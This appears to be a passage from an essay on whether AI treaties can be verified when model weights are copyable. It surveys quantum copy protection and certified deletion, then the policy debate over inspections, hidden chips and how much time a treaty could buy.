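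Wootters and Zurek proved in *A single quantum cannot be cloned* (1982) that no machine can copy every such state. Their later article, *The no-cloning theorem* (Wootters and Zurek, 2025), gives a short version of the proof. Suppose a machine copies the two basic states correctly:

|0⟩ → |0⟩|0⟩

|1⟩ → |1⟩|1⟩

Quantum mechanics is *linear*, which means that a machine acts on each part of a superposition separately and the results add up. If someone puts in a|0⟩ + b|1⟩, the machine must therefore produce:

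a|0⟩|0⟩ + b|1⟩|1⟩

But two separate copies of the original would be:

(a|0⟩ + b|1⟩)(a|0⟩ + b|1⟩) = a²|0⟩|0⟩ + ab|0⟩|1⟩ + ab|1⟩|0⟩ + b²|1⟩|1⟩

The two results match only if the middle terms vanish, so either a or b must be zero. The machine therefore works for plain 0s and 1s but fails for every superposition of them. Computers can copy a model's weights because they are stored as plain 0s and 1s.

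### Programs as quantum states

Scott Aaronson asked in 2009 whether a seller could supply a program as a quantum state that a customer could run but not copy. In *Quantum Copy-Protection and Quantum Money* (Aaronson, 2011), the seller prepares a quantum state from an ordinary description of a function f, and the customer uses the state to calculate f(x) for any input x. A pirate who buys k of these programs and hands out more than k should do hardly better than someone who hands out the k originals along with programs that guess f(x).

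A program stored as a quantum state can be run many times if it is reliable enough. Measuring a quantum state usually disturbs it, but a measurement with an almost certain outcome disturbs it very little. If the program gives the right answer with probability 1 − ε, the customer can recover a state within about √ε of the original, on a standard scale from 0 to 1.

The no-cloning theorem alone does not make the program secure. A pirate with unlimited computing power could work out which function the state represents and prepare new copies, so any scheme must also rely on some calculation being too hard for a pirate to do in practice. Aaronson proved that copy protection is possible for a very broad class of functions if everyone has access to an idealised quantum device. The proof covers only pirates who try to more than double the number of programs they have. Nobody could build the idealised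 device, so theorists have since looked for schemes that work without it.

### Learning a program from its answers

Aaronson also proved that no scheme can protect a function that a customer can learn by using it. Suppose a protected program multiplies its input by one secret number and adds another. A customer enters 0 and gets 7, then enters 1 and gets 10. The program must multiply by 3 and add 7, so the customer can write a new program that does the same thing without copying the quantum state.

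Distillation is an attack of this kind on a language model. Copy protection could not prevent distillation, because a customer must be able to get answers from the program, but it would force a thief to train a new model instead of copying a file.

*Secure Software Leasing* (Ananth and La Placa, 2020) constructs functions that a pirate can copy even though nobody can efficiently learn them from their answers. Given any working quantum program for one of these functions, the pirate can convert it back into an ordinary program by examining the program itself. The proof relies on two widely used kinds of cryptographic assumption. *A Note on Copy-Protection from Random Oracles* (2022) extends the result to programs that are only approximately correct.

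These results rule out a scheme that protects every unlearnable function, but some functions can still be protected. *New Approaches for Quantum Copy-Protection* (2020) conjectures that these include programs that can carry a permanent identifying mark. Behera, Cakan and Goyal (2026), in *Decisional Monogamy-of-Entanglement for Coset States and Applications to Unclonable Cryptography*, give schemes that need no idealised device for several groups of functions, including programs that check whether an input matches a secret password. None of this establishes whether a large language model could be protected.

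Behera and colleagues also show how to make decryption keys that nobody can split into two working keys. A broadcaster could use them to stop subscribers from sharing access to encrypted television. The keys would not be enough to protect AI weights, because an owner who decrypted the weights once would have them as ordinary data and could copy them.

### Leasing and certified deletion

Ananth and La Placa also studied a weaker goal, *secure software leasing*. A customer receives a program as a quantum state and later returns it for the owner to test, after which the customer should be unable to run the program. Broadbent, Jeffery and colleagues point out in *Secure Software Leasing Without Assumptions* (2021) that ordinary information cannot support such a lease, because a customer can always keep a copy.

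Leasing guarantees only that a leftover copy will not work with the owner's approved software. That might be enough for a company whose customers all use that software, but a government could write its own. Ananth and La Placa built a leasing scheme for a limited group of functions, but their impossibility result also applies to leasing.

*Certified deletion* protects stored data instead of a program. In *Quantum encryption with certified deletion* (Broadbent and Islam, 2019), the sender encrypts a message using photons, some polarised vertically or horizontally and others diagonally, and the recipient does not know which are which. To delete the message, the recipient measures every photon diagonally, which destroys the information needed to decrypt it, and returns the results. The sender then checks the results for the diagonal photons. A recipient who had kept that information by measuring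 the photons vertically or horizontally would get many of these results wrong.

Broadbent and Islam compare this to returning a locked safe. Someone who never had the safe and its key at the same time cannot have seen what was inside. A government could similarly deposit an encrypted model with an inspection agency and later confirm that the agency had given it up. But the proof does not help once the recipient has decrypted the model, which is necessary to run it in the ordinary way. According to *Hybrid Encryption with Certified Deletion in Preprocessing Model* (2026), the original scheme also needs a new secret key for each encryption, at least as long as the message. For a one-terabyte model, the key would be at least a terabyte.

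### How far away a quantum language model is

*How To Track Qubits Through Space and Time* (Bartusek, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a method even closer to what inspectors want. It lets someone prove that a secret function can be computed at one particular place and nowhere else. The method applies only to functions that quantum copy protection can cover, and the proof that it works assumes an ideal way of making programs unreadable.

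Experiments are at a much earlier stage. Bartusek and colleagues cite several recent experiments that used quantum signals to check a location, which they describe as a task for today's small, error-prone quantum devices. These experiments show that someone is at the location, but they don't show that a program exists only there.

A one-terabyte language model has 8 trillion bits, and a given number of qubits cannot reliably store more than the same number of ordinary bits. Unless its owner could compress the model greatly, a copy-protected quantum version would need roughly 8 trillion qubits, 8 million times as many as a machine with a million qubits would have. The qubits would also have to keep their state for as long as anyone wanted to use the model.

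### Models that already exist

Neither encryption nor quantum copy protection can secure a model whose weights have existed as ordinary data. A developer could encrypt the weights in front of inspectors and still have an unencrypted checkpoint on a drive. Encrypting the developer's copy achieves even less if the weights are already public.

A perfect quantum computer would not solve this problem. In Aaronson's scheme, the seller keeps the ordinary description of the function and can use it to make any number of quantum programs. The scheme protects the seller against copying by customers, but under a treaty the seller may be the party inspectors suspect.

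Developers could train new models in sealed hardware from the first step. The chips would generate the keys themselves, and no person would ever have the unencrypted weights. Inspectors would have to approve the hardware before training began and keep checking the seals for as long as the model existed. They would still need compute accounting, because the developer could train a second model on chips outside the system.

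## The dispute over whether copying defeats AI treaties

All sides accept that people can copy model weights. Some conclude that governments should stop modeling AI treaties on nuclear ones, or avoid AI arms control altogether. Others would keep nuclear inspectors' methods but doubt the comparison between AI and nuclear weapons. Still others think governments could verify many AI agreements within a few years. Many of these disagreements would remain even if nobody could copy a model.

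### Critics of the nuclear model and of AI arms control

An AI Frontiers article describes nuclear non-proliferation as an export cartel, which works only if its members control something others cannot get elsewhere. According to the article, AI has no equivalent. Finished models are software, and companies profit from spreading them. Chips come closest to plutonium, but smugglers have taken many into China, and Chinese firms may eventually match today's leading chipmakers.

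Only the point about finished models depends on copying. The points about chips are economic and count more against export controls than against a treaty. If China made all its own chips, foreign suppliers could no longer withhold them, but inspectors could still count them if China agreed to let them in. Chips would still be harder to track than plutonium. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* points out that they are not radioactive, so radiation detectors at borders cannot pick them up.

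AI Frontiers also argues that even one old nuclear weapon transforms a country's position, whereas AI becomes more useful by degrees. Any limit on AI would therefore be somewhat arbitrary, but governments have set arbitrary limits before, as when the superpowers capped the size of underground nuclear tests in 1974. The article argues instead for standards bodies like the International Civil Aviation Organization, which could make ordinary AI products safer but would give a government little assurance about a rival's secret project.

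In *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*, Dodge and Hochberg (2026) argue that the United States should develop AI as fast as possible and deny China the means to keep up. They observe that the same model can write a legal brief in the morning and a phishing campaign at noon, "with no inspectable change in inventory". This problem concerns how a model is used, and inspectors would face it even if nobody could copy the model. The example counts against a ban on phishing by AI, but not against a limit on training.

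Dodge and Hochberg add that computing time, weights, engineering talent and electricity generation are not "amenable to inspections or ceilings". That is too sweeping, since inspectors can count chips and meter electricity, even if they cannot establish exactly what the chips did. Dodge and Hochberg's own policy also depends on knowing where chips go. They acknowledge that enforcement is poor, and cite a Reuters review that found at least 11 Chinese entities seeking access to restricted chips through cloud services.

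Their main objection is political. They expect China to cheat while American courts hold American companies to the treaty, and they think a slowdown would help China because it is behind. The first point is a reason to inspect Chinese data centres instead of relying on Chinese courts. But better detection would not have helped in their example of Germany after the First World War, because other governments knew that Germany was violating the Treaty of Versailles and did not stop it. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) draws a similar lesson from Iran, where consequences can come decades after inspectors identify a violation. Copying makes such delays more dangerous, because a model may have already spread if a government hesitates for a month.

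### Keeping the methods but doubting the comparison

In an essay in the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026), Ankit Panda warns that "fissile material is not compute". Physics lets the IAEA define a significant quantity of plutonium largely in advance. A threshold for computing is harder to set because a model's abilities also depend on its data, design and training methods. The more than 60 specialists the federation convened in February 2026 doubted that governments could create a full AI equivalent of the non-proliferation system, but several thought that narrow agreements and regular expert meetings were plausible first steps.

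Panda and Christopher David LaRoche developed the criticism in Foreign Affairs in September 2026. *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (Gibbons, 2026) quotes their view that nuclear weapons have "no comparable analog to the public release" of a powerful, general-purpose technology. This difference does depend on copying, because anyone can copy weights that a developer has published. LaRoche and Panda (2026) argued on a podcast, *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy*, that governing AI at home was more urgent than international frameworks. Domestic rules would also help with a treaty, since a government cannot make a complete declaration without knowing what its own companies hold.

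Panda and McKeon still think verification is one area where nuclear experience is useful. They advise AI researchers to prepare the technical work before a political opportunity appears, and not to plan only for the worst case.

The dispute also covers what inspectors can measure. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) notes that nuclear verification relies on physical measurements that experts can check independently, while nobody has a comparable way to detect harmful AI behaviour before it happens. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* points out that tests can show that a model has a dangerous ability but cannot prove that it lacks one. Both papers are right about treaties that limit abilities. A treaty that limits chips or training operations can use physical measurements, but then Panda's objection applies, because computing power is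 only a rough guide to danger.

### The trade-off between transparency and security

In 2020 the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman offered an explanation of why arms control is so rare. A state will sign only if it can see enough to catch cheating, but the same access may show its rival where to attack in a war. Let A be the least access that the inspecting state will accept, and B the most that the inspected state will grant. They can agree only if:

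A ≤ B

The problem is worst where permitted and forbidden work share a building. Vaynman and fellow political scientist Tristan Volpe contrast missile silos, which are large, fixed and easy to recognise, with biotechnology, where the same fermenter can make beer, vaccines or weapons. *Proving the Negative* (Daley 2026) places AI data centres between the two because they are easy to spot, but one building may serve customers, spies and the armed forces. Inspectors checking a training run there might also learn how quickly the country could mobilise its computing power in a crisis.

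Better monitoring technology may not make agreement easier. Software that extracts more from the same records lowers A, the access inspectors need, but it also lets a rival extract more secrets, which lowers B, the access the inspected state will accept. Suppose that, on an arbitrary scale, A falls from 60 to 50 while B falls from 55 to 40. The gap grows from 5 to 10, and agreement becomes harder to reach. Daley expects the gap to keep widening, because when the inspected state releases less data, doubts about its compliance grow and the treaty's opponents in the other country demand more access.

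Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), accept the trade-off but think it is often manageable. Its severity depends on how sensitive the information is, how much irrelevant information inspectors see, and how much the rival's spies already know. Saddam Hussein obstructed weapons inspectors partly because he feared foreign powers would use what the inspectors learned to attack his regime. A check that revealed only whether a state had complied would avoid this problem.

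Harack and colleagues would approach this ideal with cryptographic commitments and a neutral data centre, where each side could run secret tests on the other's secret data. Daley recommends the same general approach but considers it unproven against a hostile state. Recent experiments have reduced leakage in six limited verification tasks, but they are far from showing that a whole treaty could work this way. Even a series of "pass" results might reveal how often a laboratory trains new models.

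Copying worsens the trade-off between inspection and security, because an inspector who can read a weights file may be able to leave with a copy of the model. A treaty that banned possession would require the most intrusive inspections, because any drive in the country could hold a copy.

### Why some researchers think AI agreements are verifiable

Harack and colleagues assess several kinds of agreement under four pessimistic assumptions: developers can train large models across many small data centres with little loss of efficiency, algorithms may improve rapidly, armies and intelligence agencies will use AI for secret work, and treaties may have to cover that work too.

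| Agreement | Verifiable today? | After five years of serious effort? |
|---|---|---|
| Pooling resources for an international project | Yes | Yes |
| Sharing AI chips or knowledge of AI risks | Yes, if the sender accepts the risk of misuse | Yes, with the same condition |
| Detecting and responding to emergencies involving AI computing | No | Maybe |
| Rules on computing in data centres | No | Yes |
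| Rules on AI-enabled weapons | Very limited | Limited |

For data centres, Harack and colleagues would use either the confidential computing features of existing chips or new devices on the network cables. They think engineers might design and install the network devices after as little as several months of focused work, whereas new features inside chips would take years to spread. The estimate of several months looks optimistic, since nobody has yet built a complete system, and Harack and colleagues acknowledge many open questions about its cost and difficulty.

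None of their four assumptions concerns a large stock of undeclared chips. They expect satellites and intelligence agencies to limit what a state can hide, but concede that secret chip production could make compute accounting misleading.

These conclusions are more compatible with the critics' argument about copying than they first appear. Harack and colleagues do not propose a way to find a copy on a hidden drive. They prefer to control how developers create models rather than how people use them, much as a treaty might restrict coal and steel rather than tanks. When one state shares knowledge or resources with another, they expect later misuse to remain the main obstacle even with better tools.

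Scher and colleagues, who wrote the MIRI draft treaty, agree that verification research is at an early stage. (Aaron Scher also contributed to the Harack report, so the two groups are not fully independent.) But they see monitoring as what allows people to keep using AI chips safely. This implies that owners should switch off any chips that inspectors cannot monitor well enough. Weak verification therefore leads Scher and colleagues towards stricter limits, but leads Dodge and Hochberg to reject a treaty.

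### How much time a treaty could buy

Even a treaty that worked would lose its grip as algorithms improved. The time before a cheat could secretly train a model of a given ability is roughly:

years gained = ln(C / H) / ln(g)

C is the number of operations that training requires today, H is the number that the cheat's hidden chips can perform in a year, and g is the factor by which training efficiency improves each year. Scher and colleagues estimate that g is about 3. The table also shows a slower rate of 1.5, which assumes that a treaty restricts research. Both cases assume that each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second and that the chips do not improve.

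| Hidden chips | Operations needed today | Years gained if g = 3 | Years gained if g = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 10²⁵ | 3.6 | 9.6 |
| 16 | 10²⁷ | 7.7 | 21 |
| 1,000 | 10²⁵ | None | None |
| 1,000 | 10²⁷ | 4.0 | 10.8 |

Slowing research gains more time than any plausible improvement to the meters. Faster chips would shorten all these periods, and so would a leak, because anyone who obtained the finished weights could skip the training. The table therefore gives the longest delay a treaty could achieve, assuming nobody copies the model first.

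A leak of model weights would matter less if using them dangerously also required many chips. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) argues that, under most plausible treaties, anyone using AI to automate forbidden research would need both the weights of a capable model and unmonitored chips.

The critics also expect the controls they discuss to give only temporary advantages. According to AI Frontiers, export controls give a country time before competitors catch up. Dodge and Hochberg cite estimates that the West's hold on chipmaking and other key inputs will last five to ten years, and they would use that time to extend the American lead. Gibbons wants time for the US government to deal with the threats from advanced AI, and Baker and colleagues want time to build defences.

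Without a treaty, such a window can be short. In April 2026 Anthropic disclosed that Mythos Preview had found thousands of previously unknown software flaws, across every major operating system and browser. The company gave selected defenders early access, and they had about five months before Zhipu's open-weight model caught up.

Even five months is useful for repairing software. A temporary treaty makes most sense for dangers like this, where defences can improve faster than the dangerous ability spreads. If a model could cause a catastrophe that nobody could defend against, a few years' delay would help only if people used the time to find a defence.

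### Facts, acceptable risk and the terms of the treaty

Experiments could settle some of the factual disputes, though not whether China would cheat. Engineers can test whether network taps withstand a determined attack, and investigators can practise looking for hidden chips. Daley notes that an international group of scientists spent two decades testing methods that governments later adopted for the nuclear test ban, and thinks AI will need much shorter cycles.

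Governments would still have to decide how much risk to accept. In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year to check a ban on underground nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. Seismologists could estimate what would go undetected with each number of inspections, but could not say which number was enough. Opponents of a ban pointed out that a state could muffle an explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity. This was physically possible, but how practical it was depended on the geology and on what other evidence the digging would leave. Daley expects similar arguments over AI, with opponents treating every conceivable way to evade a treaty as proof that it can't be verified.

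Other disagreements arise because people have different treaties in mind. If a treaty bans possession of an existing model, the critics are right that copying defeats verification, and neither Harack and colleagues nor the MIRI draft offers a remedy. If a treaty limits new training or very large deployments, hidden chips and poor measurements are bigger problems than copying. Even then, as Daley puts it, detecting a forbidden training run "provides information, not a warning" if someone has already copied the finished model.
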